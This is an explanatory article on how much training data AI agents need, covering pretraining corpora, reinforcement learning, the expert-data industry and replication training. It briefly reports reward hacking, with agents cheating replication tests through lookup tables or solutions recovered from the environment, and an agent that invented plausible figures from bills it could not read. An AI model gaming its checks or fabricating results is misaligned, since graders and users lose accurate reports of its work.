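# How much data AI agents need to learn a job

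## What counts as training data for an agent, and how it is measured

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer one action at a time, such as opening a file, running a script or filling in a form. A large language model reads the result of each action and chooses the next. Developers first train that model on trillions of words, while a new hire in an accounts department learns the job in months. Whether an agent needs data on the scale of trillions of words for every kind of work, or only once, affects when companies could hand office jobs to machines. Much of the disagreement about how much data agents need comes from people counting different things.

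The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks of each occupation. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) found 18,796 task requirements in it across 923 occupations, or about 20 per occupation. An accountant's would include reconciling bank statements with the ledger, closing the month's books and preparing tax returns. To learn these tasks, a model might need only a textbook, a week of watching one accountant, or the recorded careers of thousands of accountants. The amount depends on what the model has already learned and which data one counts.

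### Three meanings of sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. For language models, the term covers three quantities that writers often fail to distinguish.

The largest measure is all the data used to train a model, from the first web page onward. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts this at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for a frontier model (a token is the unit of text, image or action data that a model reads or writes). That is close to a million times what Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood. A second measure is marginal data, the extra data that an already trained model needs to become competent at one more task. Patel is describing marginal data when he writes that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who produce worked examples and grading guides. A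 third measure is the number of examples a finished model needs within a session, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the optimists' case that efficiency within a session is what matters, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

These quantities can differ enormously for the same system. The company Standard Intelligence trained a model called FDM-1 on screen recordings from an 11-million-hour collection. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* reports that FDM-1 then learned to steer a car around a block in San Francisco, using arrow keys, from less than one hour of driving data. Steering around a block is a much narrower task than driving. Still, one could accurately describe FDM-1 as needing a huge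 amount of data or very little, depending on whether one counts the whole training run or only the last hour.

### How an agent acquires a skill

Training proceeds in stages, and "sample" means something different at each one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a recent example of these stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model is trained on a very large body of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its penalty is −log p, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. One sample is therefore one token together with the text before it. The text can include accounting standards, textbooks and forum answers about tax, but it contains far fewer records of an accountant working through a set of accounts. For coding, DeepSeek partly addresses this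 kind of gap by adding agentic data (records of step-by-step action) in a later phase called mid-training.

The next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now a good solution to a task in the target field. For an agent, the natural sample is a trajectory, the step-by-step record of one attempt. Wang and colleagues recorded 48 attempts by hired professionals on 16 office tasks, storing every mouse and keyboard action with a screenshot. The average attempt contained 5,831 raw actions, or 981 after the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls. AI agents averaged 34 steps on the same tasks, partly because they wrote programs where people clicked and typed. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how much work a trajectory contains.

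Paying people to record and annotate trajectories is expensive, so some developers extract them from existing video. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) detects the actions in public screen recordings and fills in the content of each action. Standard Intelligence also inferred actions from what appears on the screen. If a "K" appears, for example, somebody probably pressed the K key. It trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of recordings that contractors had annotated, then ran the model over 11 million hours of video.

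Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the expert's example with the model's own practice. The developer builds an environment, a software setting with tasks and a way of grading them. For the accountant this might be a copy of a bookkeeping package, a fictional company's accounts and a script that checks whether the March reconciliation balances. The model attempts the task many times, and each attempt is called a rollout. In the method DeepSeek uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the grader scores a group of rollouts on the same task. Each rollout then receives an advantage

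A = (r − m) / s,

where r is its score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0. The successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures −0.58, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. The model must therefore be able to succeed now and then before practice can help, which is Patel's explanation of why developers still buy so many expert examples.

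A sample in RLVR is a task plus a group of rollouts, which Patel puts at hundreds to thousands per task. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, points out that the method has worked best in areas where the reward is clearly defined, such as mathematics and coding. Much of accounting fits that description, but a memo on how to treat an unusual lease does not. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes grading against a written rubric, with the model itself trained as the judge. DeepSeek runs imitation and reinforcement learning separately for each target domain, such as mathematics, coding or agent work. It then combines the resulting specialists by distillation, in which a single model produces its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists would have assigned.

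In-context learning happens after training, while someone is using the model. The sample is whatever the user puts into the session, such as a manual or one worked example. Wang and colleagues report a case close to bookkeeping, in which an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It failed to read them and invented plausible numbers. Given an outline of a human worker's procedure, it went through the bills one by one and completed the task correctly. The same kind of help made no difference on a data-analysis task where the agent struggled to navigate the files, probably because it already knew the procedure but could not execute it. A single example can therefore teach an agent a method without giving it the ability to carry that method out. The model also loses what it learned this way when the session ends, unless developers find a way to write it back into the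 weights, which is the aim of continual learning.

### Converting between tokens, trajectories and working time

For English text a token is about three quarters of a word, though the ratio depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, as counted by its own tokenizer, and estimates that the same text would exceed 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers compared. A 20 percent difference between the token counts of two corpora may therefore be due only to their tokenizers.

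A token count can be converted into working time using the number of tokens in an hour of video. Patel puts this at about 1 million. Google's documentation for its Gemini models supports that figure for high-resolution video, where one second, with one frame and sound, takes about 300 tokens, or 1.08 million an hour. At low resolution, a second takes about 100 tokens, or 360,000 an hour. Using Patel's figure, a work-year of 2,000 hours is 2 billion tokens, so 100 trillion tokens equal 50,000 work-years.

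That result depends heavily on the encoder, the component that turns images into tokens. According to Standard Intelligence, ordinary vision-language models use a million tokens for one minute of screen video at 30 frames a second, while its own encoder fits an hour and 40 minutes into the same number of tokens.

Counting only text and actions changes the answer far more. Roh, Esomonu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining workweek variations in computer usage patterns*, analysed two years of monitoring data from 789 office workers, including accountants, at a Texas energy company. On a typical day a worker typed about 430 words, clicked 1,850 times and scrolled 1,200 times. At one token for each click and scroll, that is about 3,600 tokens a day, or 0.9 million in a year of 250 working days. This excludes what the worker read or heard. Patel's rough average of 2,000 words of language an hour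 would add 5.3 million tokens, for a total of about 6 million.

| Record of the work | Tokens per work-year | Work-years in 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Video at 30 frames a second, ordinary encoder | 120 billion | 830 |
| Video at 1 million tokens an hour | 2 billion | 50,000 |
| Video at 30 frames a second, Standard Intelligence's encoder | 1.2 billion | 83,000 |
| Video at one frame a second, low resolution | 720 million | 140,000 |
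| Typing, clicks and scrolls, plus language read and heard | 6 million | 16 million |
| Typing, clicks and scrolls only | 0.9 million | 110 million |

Dropping the video makes the token count for a work-year about 300 times smaller, or over 2,000 times smaller if one also drops what the worker reads. The text figures are rough, but even an accountant who read without pause at 250 words a minute would take in only 40 million tokens a year, a fiftieth of the video count. For accounting, the text-and-actions count is probably the better measure, since most of what matters on the screen is words and numbers, and the agents that Wang and colleagues studied worked overwhelmingly through code. Video counts suit jobs that depend on looking, such as design.

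The choice between counting video and counting text and actions also affects arguments about learning within a session. Patel mentions the common remark that new employees take six months or more to become productive, and asks whether those months could fit into a model's context window, the number of tokens it can hold in a session. Six months of video is a billion tokens, a thousand times the window of *DeepSeek-V4*, while six months of text and actions is about 3 million tokens, or three times the window.

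Trajectories are harder to convert into tokens. If each of the 981 actions in the average human recording comes with a screenshot, and each screenshot takes 258 tokens, as a video frame above low resolution does under Google's count, one trajectory is about 250,000 tokens. A model's attempt at a long task can use many more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* cites an allowance of about 16 million tokens per task when the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's o3 model. A hundred rollouts of that length would use 1.6 billion tokens on one task, nearly as many as a work-year of video.

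Because rollouts vary so much, some researchers measure reinforcement learning by task-time, the time people would need to do the tasks in the training set. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates this for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. Its developers used roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person 50,000 hours at five minutes each. The essay gives this as about six years, counting every hour of the day; in work-years of 2,000 hours, it is 25. The essay also estimates that reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining would take around 10,000 years of task-time, which converts to work-years in the same way. Task-time counts each problem once, however many times the model attempts it.

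### How large current training corpora are

Published totals from 2026 range from about 8 trillion to 33 trillion tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has the lowest total, from successive stages of 6.4, 1.4, 0.22 and 0.14 trillion. Both models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) received 10.5 trillion, a little less than *Motif 3*. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion. According to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, the Chinese company Z.ai raised its total from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* reached 33 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the figure for their strongest models, so the hundreds of trillions at the top of Patel's range are an estimate.

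The number of tokens a model processes can also include repeats. Beam's developers had 13.7 trillion unique tokens and repeated many of them, using code 2.3 times on average and English web text 1.5 times. The composition of the data matters as much for the accountant. Web text makes up 40 percent of Beam's mixture, code 35 percent, scientific and technical material 24 percent, and everything else less than 1 percent. No category is set aside for records of people doing office work. Code comes closest because it is the finished product of a job and programmers often publish it, whereas companies keep their ledgers private. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens equal 16,500 work-years of video by volume, but they do not contain 16,500 years of recorded work. Records of work have to come mostly from the later stages of training, and there is no agreement on how many are needed.

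Patel argues that each skill needs its own large body of expert data. Barnett and colleagues expect practice across thousands of varied environments to produce models that learn a new task from a few examples. A third view is that models can automate the work even if they remain poor learners, because developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. Patel accepts this view for the common tasks of white-collar jobs.

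## The view that each skill needs its own large body of data

In June 2026 Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued that AI models have improved mainly because developers gave them broader and better data, and that the models still learn little more efficiently than before. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning as a way to produce data, in which the developer uses computing power to find successful attempts for the model to learn from. Since the model learns nothing from practice until it sometimes succeeds, the developer must first buy demonstrations from people who can do the task.

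These demonstrations are very specific. Patel points to job listings from Mercor and Surge, two companies that recruit experts to produce training data. They have advertised for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel argues that a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person does not. His claim is about the additional data needed for each new skill, so it would hold even if one ignored the trillions of tokens already used to train the model. If he is right, bank reconciliations, tax returns and the monthly close could each require its own team of accountants to write examples and rubrics.

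Patel contrasts the model's hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task with a student's one or two at a textbook problem. Other figures are at the low end of his range or below it. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers, and several wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Redwood Research's blog gives a guess of 100 to 1,000 attempts for a hard software task. Reusing tasks explains some of the difference. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume that a model attempts a task 64 times per training run and that each task is used five times, for 320 attempts in all.

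Patel's last piece of evidence is how fast rivals catch up. Epoch AI had reported that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by only four months. A rival can ask a leading model questions through its public interface and train on the answers, but it cannot learn the model's architecture or training settings that way. Patel concludes that data must be driving most of the progress, since otherwise catching up would be harder.

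The four-month gap has other possible explanations. DeepSeek publishes its training methods in detail, so competitors can copy algorithms as well as data. They can also buy data from the same suppliers. Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) think Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that purchased environments account for much of the improvement in two of those developers' models (*RL Environments and RL for Science*, SemiAnalysis). Mercor also plans to seek customers among Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. These purchases support the claim that data matters, but they weaken the argument that rivals get it by copying a model's outputs.

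In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), Will Depue shares Patel's view of data but makes the opposite prediction about rivals, expecting their models to diverge as developers train on exclusive collections. Exclusive data would offer little protection if a competitor could recover most of its value from a model's answers. Two company founders told Barber and Denain that exclusivity raises the price of data four- or fivefold, so the developers who pay for it apparently expect at least a temporary lead.

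### Whether progress has come from data or algorithms

Ten months before Patel, Beren Millidge made a related argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever computing power does not explain. Millidge argues that a large part of this remainder is better data. His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 far outperforms Meta's older Llama 2, although the two have nearly identical architectures and training set-ups. Qwen3's developers used more data and matched it much more closely to the abilities that people test, though Millidge suggests that Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008.

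Millidge offered this as a practitioner's judgement, without measurements, and proposed checking it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same computing power, to see where the gains come from. Patel later published a similar experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). It takes one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trains small models on the combinations, and scores them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest training budget, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

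This is good evidence for Millidge's claim at small scale, but it may not hold for frontier models, because small models have little spare capacity and benefit more from careful filtering. Many changes to model design matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, and a small experiment cannot measure that benefit. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade came from innovations whose benefit grows with computing power.

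The experiment provides even less evidence about expert data, because most of its text collections are different selections from the same scrape of the web, and none contains commissioned examples of people doing a job. It does show that the amount of data a model needs depends on the data's quality. If developers increase model size and token count in proportion, a 12-fold saving in computing power means that the same learner reaches the same score with about 3.5 times fewer tokens.

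Millidge's conclusion about data made him expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) slightly later than before. He compares current training to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose developers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. Developers now pay specialists for worked examples and train a model to imitate them. Millidge reasons that a model that needs this much help with each skill still lacks the general ability to learn that AGI would require. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and he thinks it is unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. He also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, including new training methods and changes in architecture.

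Depue starts from a similar premise but is much more optimistic about automation. He thinks existing methods are nearly sufficient for most economically valuable work, and that the speed of automation depends on how fast developers can collect data about that work. He writes that models would surely be as good at accounting as they are at software engineering if they had as much data on accounting as on code. Depue and Millidge can both be right, since Depue is forecasting the automation of jobs and Millidge the arrival of a general learner.

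### Why some checkable tasks are still hard to practise

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that reinforcement learning requires tasks to have what he calls grindability as well as a checkable result. A task is grindable if the developer can run many attempts in parallel, each from the same starting point, in a simulator that always responds the same way. Patel uses this requirement to explain why computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software through the screen, had improved more slowly than coding. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return, but much harder to let it attempt the task a thousand times.

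Coding meets both conditions unusually well. Kourabi and Dylan Patel describe how one public project, SWE-rebench, turned the history of open-source software into practice tasks. It started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 repositories and selected those that came with tests. It then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand and every test that had failed passed afterwards. This left 21,336 tasks, and a developer can copy each one into as many identical containers as it likes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, to train its V3.2 model. Programmers had already written the problems, solutions and tests as part of their work, so nobody had to hire hundreds of experts to produce them.

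A developer cannot send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout because Amazon blocks them, so it has to build a copy of the site. A bookkeeping agent likewise needs a copy of the bookkeeping software. Building these copies takes a lot of labour, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many of them are too buggy to be useful. Patel mentions other reasons for the lag, such as the shortage of good image and video data in pretraining.

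In mid-2026, Patel expected rapid progress once models could write accurate copies of applications themselves. Developers were already reducing the shortage by buying copies. OpenAI had bought hundreds of website replicas by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Dylan Patel. In November, Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had acquired Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Standard Intelligence's 11 million hours of screen recordings address the lack of video. These purchases and recordings don't show how well agents now operate the original software, but they suggest that the lag came largely from a shortage that money can fix, which makes computer use weak evidence for a lasting limit.

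Patel's stronger examples are winning a lawsuit, building a business and getting a candidate elected. An agent can attempt these only by dealing with real people, and the result may take years. Nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it. Laboratory science is an intermediate case. Scientists can repeat an experiment, but Kourabi and Dylan Patel estimate that a single biological experiment takes several hours and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts would cost $64,000, while 64 attempts at a coding task cost very little.

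Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks, the web contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. For example, people have written a lot about how to raise money for a company, but there is no equivalent of GitHub for the negotiations themselves. In his view, simulation would not fill the gap, because it would have to predict how customers or investors will respond, and nobody knows that until somebody makes them an offer. Learning more efficiently would not be enough either, because even a very efficient learner needs some relevant data.

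That argument doesn't hold for every new situation. A lawyer can win a case without having argued the same one before, by drawing on experience of similar cases. Patel and Reed both doubt that models can yet do this well enough to move from practice tasks to something like running a business, though Patel calls it an open empirical question. Their argument is stronger for some parts of a job than for others. An accountant's reconciliations are easy to copy and check, but it is hard to do either with the work of persuading a client to change how it keeps its records.

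### The industry that supplies expert data

The main buyers are a handful of AI developers. Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 percent of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor told investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. Roughly two-thirds of the revenue goes to the contractors who do the work, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

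Those contractors design tasks, write model solutions and decide how to grade the results. Software engineers build the environments around the tasks. Kourabi and Dylan Patel counted more than 35 new companies selling environments in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees. They report that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen suppliers, which helps keep prices down, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more overall. OpenAI is also building its own data team to avoid paying the suppliers' margins. The prices below come from their report and from Barber and Denain.

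| What the developer buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One practice task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task (rare) | $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

A copy is expensive to build, but a developer can spread the cost over hundreds of tasks and reuse the copy for later models. If a copy costs $300,000 and supports 300 tasks, the software adds $1,000 to the cost of each task.

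Estimates of total spending differ. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article from December 2025, gives a rough figure of over $10 billion for that year, based on investors and industry insiders. Depue puts sales by outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year in mid-2026, excluding the developers' own data teams. Mercor's figures show that the market was growing fast, so the later estimate is probably lower because it includes less. Depue forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to almost double every year from his mid-2026 figure.

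Developers still spend far more on computing power than on data. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is more than Depue's estimate of a full year's sales by all outside data suppliers, though Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers.

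### What the spending shows about how much data a model needs

A developer will keep buying data as long as the improvement is worth more than the price, even if the model became competent long before. The large sums developers spend on data therefore don't show that models need all of it.

Erdil and colleagues show how the cost of computing power alone can push up spending on data. They assume that one attempt at a task uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. With 64 attempts, a training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. A developer that will spend $2,400 practising on a task has good reason to pay for a well-made one, because a cheap task with a faulty grader would waste the computing power. The price a developer is willing to pay rises with the length and number of attempts, even if the model learns as much from each task as before. Erdil and colleagues work at Mechanize,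 which sells environments and benefits from high prices, but their reasoning does not depend on the exact figures.

A simple calculation shows how far the amount bought can exceed the amount needed. Suppose that an accounting agent's error rate after n practice tasks is 1/√n, that a flawless agent would be worth V dollars to its developer, and that each task costs p dollars. The developer's profit is

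V(1 − 1/√n) − pn,

which is highest when n = (V/2p)^(2/3). At $1,000 a task, a developer that values a flawless agent at $1 billion would buy about 6,300 tasks. If the market for accounting agents grew and V rose to $10 billion, it would buy about 29,000. In both cases the agent would reach 90 percent accuracy after only 100 tasks. The real relationship between practice and error is unknown, but any learner that keeps improving slowly would produce the same pattern.

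Depue's own argument supports this reading. He expects the value of an additional dataset to rise as models improve, because the last 1 percent can make the difference between an agent that helps with a job and one that does all of it. Some of the spending also goes on things other than teaching a general skill. Foody says agents need to learn how a particular company does a task, including its systems and policies, as well as how people do the task in general. Developers also use some of what they buy only briefly. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

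The spending is still evidence that a few examples are not enough for current models to reach the standard that customers require. If they were, developers would have little reason to pay thousands of experts. But the spending does not show how many examples would have been enough. To find out, a developer would have to train copies of the same model on 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks from one occupation and compare their results on new tasks from that occupation. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* includes a broader version of this question, the marginal value of new high-quality data, in its list of questions that future research should answer.

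## The view that broad training makes new skills cheap to learn

Suppose that an accounting agent needs 1,000 practice tasks. Patel would expect a payroll agent to need about 1,000 more. Barnett and colleagues expect it to need only a few, because both agents will share a model that the developer will already have trained across thousands of environments. They accept that the whole model will require an enormous amount of data, but they disagree with Patel about how much more data each new job will require.

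### The precedent of GPT-3

Before 2020, a researcher who wanted a language model to translate, or to classify film reviews as positive or negative, usually fine-tuned a separate copy on thousands of examples of that task. OpenAI's GPT-3 made much of this unnecessary. A user could type three English sentences with their French translations, add a fourth English sentence, and let the model continue with the French. On some tasks, GPT-3 did better this way than models fine-tuned for them.

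In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning was still at the stage before GPT-3. Developers trained models on a few specialised environments, and the resulting skills deteriorated quickly outside them. Barnett and colleagues expected much broader training to fix this, as it had for text.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, draws the same lesson from an earlier pair of models. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, about a billion words, and that getting better at predicting fiction did little to improve its predictions of other text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad scrape of web pages and began to generalise. Amodei recalls giving the model a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued using a rough linear regression, though it had not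 been trained on that exact problem. He expects reinforcement learning to begin generalising too as developers extend it from competition mathematics to code and then to many other kinds of task.

Patel asked why companies build environments to teach models particular products, such as Slack, if models can learn on the fly. Amodei replied that he could speak only for Anthropic, which does not aim to cover every skill and wants varied data so that the model will generalise. Barber and Denain found that office workflows, such as navigating Salesforce or manipulating spreadsheets, were a major growth area. This does not show who is right, because a developer would buy those environments whether it wanted to teach those particular skills or to make its training data more varied.

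Training text is also easier to obtain than practice tasks. GPT-3's training text came to 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words. Typing it at 40 words a minute would take 94 million hours, or 11,000 years without a break. OpenAI only had to collect it, because people had already written it for other reasons, but no comparable stock of practice tasks with graders exists.

### How the 10,000-year estimate works

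Barnett and colleagues estimated how many tasks a developer would need in order to spend as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. They measure computing power in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. The calculation rests on a simple relationship:

computing power = tasks × attempts per task × computing power per attempt.

They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP of computing power on 600,000 mathematics problems, or about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. They take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times more, as a frontier pretraining budget. That is also 200 times the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for training DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. If the number of attempts per task and the computing power per attempt stay the same, using a thousand times the computing power requires a thousand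 times as many tasks, or 6,000 years of task-time. They round this to 10,000 years, the nearest power of ten.

The rounded figure of 10,000 years is about 44,000 work-years. That would allow more than two work-years of practice on each of the 18,796 task requirements that Wang and colleagues found in O\*NET, if spread evenly. Training on that scale could come close to covering every office task directly, even if it did not make new tasks easier to learn.

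The estimate depends heavily on how often the model attempts each task, because repeated attempts use computing power without needing new tasks.

| Attempts per task, compared with DeepSeek-R1 | Task-time needed to use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The same in work-years |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 60,000 years | 260,000 |
| The same number | 6,000 years | 26,000 |
| Ten times as many | 600 years | 2,600 |

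Barnett and colleagues say they do not know which way this number will move. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog suggested that developers might want around 10,000 attempts at a hard software task. In that case, 15 years of task-time would use up the whole budget.

DeepSeek's published settings also cast doubt on some of the inputs. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, places about 600,000 reasoning examples in a fine-tuning stage, so Barnett and colleagues may have taken their figure from the wrong part of the process. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives more detail for R1-Zero, a related model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and 10,400 steps went through the question set 1.6 times. This implies about 208,000 questions, with about 26 attempts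 at each. At five minutes per question, the 208,000 questions amount to about two years of task-time.

The same settings allow a rough check of the computing power. If every attempt had run to DeepSeek's length limit, the model would have produced about 210 billion tokens. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb allows 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 more to train on it. The total is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the original estimate. Scaling up to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 20,000 years of task-time. Most attempts were shorter than the limit, which would raise the answer, while the rule of thumb leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, which would lower it. So 10,000 years is a reasonable order of magnitude, but partly because the errors in the inputs offset each other.

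Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts per task and cite DeepSeek-R1 for that number, but DeepSeek's paper reports 16. With 16 attempts, their estimated computing cost would fall from $480 to $120 per task.

The estimate is the number of tasks needed to use a certain amount of computing power, not the point at which models become general. A developer with ten times the budget would get an estimate ten times larger, whatever its models could do. The calculation also ignores variety, so 10,000 years of competition mathematics would count the same as 10,000 years of mixed office work. Yet Barnett and colleagues go on to say that robust general performance requires tens of thousands of years of task experience. Their main support is the analogy with GPT-3, whose training text happens to represent a similar number of hours of writing. There is no obvious reason why an hour of writing and an hour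 of practice should teach a model the same amount.

### Replication training

Commissioning this much practice would be expensive. If a typical task took a person eight hours, 10,000 years of practice would be about 11 million tasks. Two months after their estimate, the three writers predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on tasks that software generates in bulk. At $2,000 each, 11 million tasks would cost $22 billion, about three times what Depue estimates outside data suppliers sell in a year.

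As a solution, Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, in which a model rebuilds existing software. The developer gives the model a detailed specification, runs the model's version and the original on the same inputs, and rewards the model when the outputs match. They suggest starting with small command-line tools, such as obscure encryption programs, and moving on to websites, professional software and games. Software is abundant, as text was for GPT-3, and each program already defines its own correct behaviour. The training should also teach habits that agents need in other work, such as following long instructions exactly and recovering from earlier mistakes.

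They acknowledge that good tests still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers seldom need to reproduce a program exactly, except when moving old software to a new system. They also doubt that replication would lead to the full automation of labour. A model could become an excellent programmer this way but remain poor at management, or at planning outside software.

Several groups took up the idea in 2026, at first mainly as a test. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a compiled program and its documentation and had them write a new version from scratch. Epoch AI ran a similar test called MirrorCode, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. Models may have seen the original code in pretraining, but they also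 rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorised.

Within months, researchers began training models on this kind of task. In *MindForge* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a strong model rebuilt programs in 562 environments, and a smaller model then learned from about 1,000 of its attempts. The smaller model's average pass rate on ProgramBench's tests rose from 38 to 50 percent, and the model also improved on seven other software benchmarks. Alibaba did this on a larger scale in *RecreationWorld* (2026). Its agents operated an application through the screen, wrote a copy and checked the copy against the original. Alibaba then fine-tuned two of its Qwen models on 35,000 of the best attempts.

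Both projects used imitation, whereas Barnett and colleagues had proposed reinforcement learning. The company General Reasoning came closer to their plan. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning across 147 environments, still far short of thousands, and some of them involve building software from scratch. Other developers mainly use other kinds of practice tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on its model, describes environments based on real software issues, terminal tasks and slide design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published enough about their training data to show how much they use replication.

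Writing tests did prove difficult, but developers can automate much of the work. In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests and revise them in response to automatic checks. Their system discards a test if the original program fails it, repeated runs give different results, a dummy program passes it, or it checks too little. The project produced 1,648 environments from 30,459 candidate repositories. Agents can still find ways to cheat, and Zarov and colleagues had to guard against problems such as lookup tables and solutions recoverable from the environment.

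These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much practice replication could supply. If each program took an engineer ten weeks, about the middle of Epoch AI's range for the bioinformatics toolkit, the 1,648 environments would hold 75 years of task-time, and all 30,459 repositories would hold about 1,400 years. That would be a substantial share of 10,000 years, but nearly all of it would be programming.

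The same method can be used for some work outside software development. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), an agent sees examples of a workflow's inputs and outputs, and must write a program that also gives the right outputs for hidden inputs. In one case it sees the geometry of a box 16 mm high and must produce the geometry for one 21 mm high. A developer could build the same kind of task from a payroll calculation, where the inputs are salaries and tax codes, but not from an accountant's conversations with clients, because no program gives the correct response.

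Rebuilding applications could also give developers the copies that agents need to practise computer use, but agents cannot yet rebuild them reliably enough. In *SWE-Recreation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five leading systems on rebuilding websites and Android apps that they could explore only through the screen. The best system fully reproduced 22.9 percent of the requirements. In Alibaba's test, which gave agents coding tools as well as control of the screen, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.1 percent overall but passed every programmatic test on only 2.8 percent of tasks. An incomplete copy may still be useful for practice, though an agent trained on it could learn the copy's mistakes.

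### The escape-velocity hypothesis

A more ambitious version of the view is that once a model has learned a wide enough range of tasks, each new task needs less training than the last. A reader who replied to Millidge's essay compared this to escape velocity. Past some point, the model could learn the remaining tasks from a few examples, as a person does, and the developer could stop building an environment for each one.

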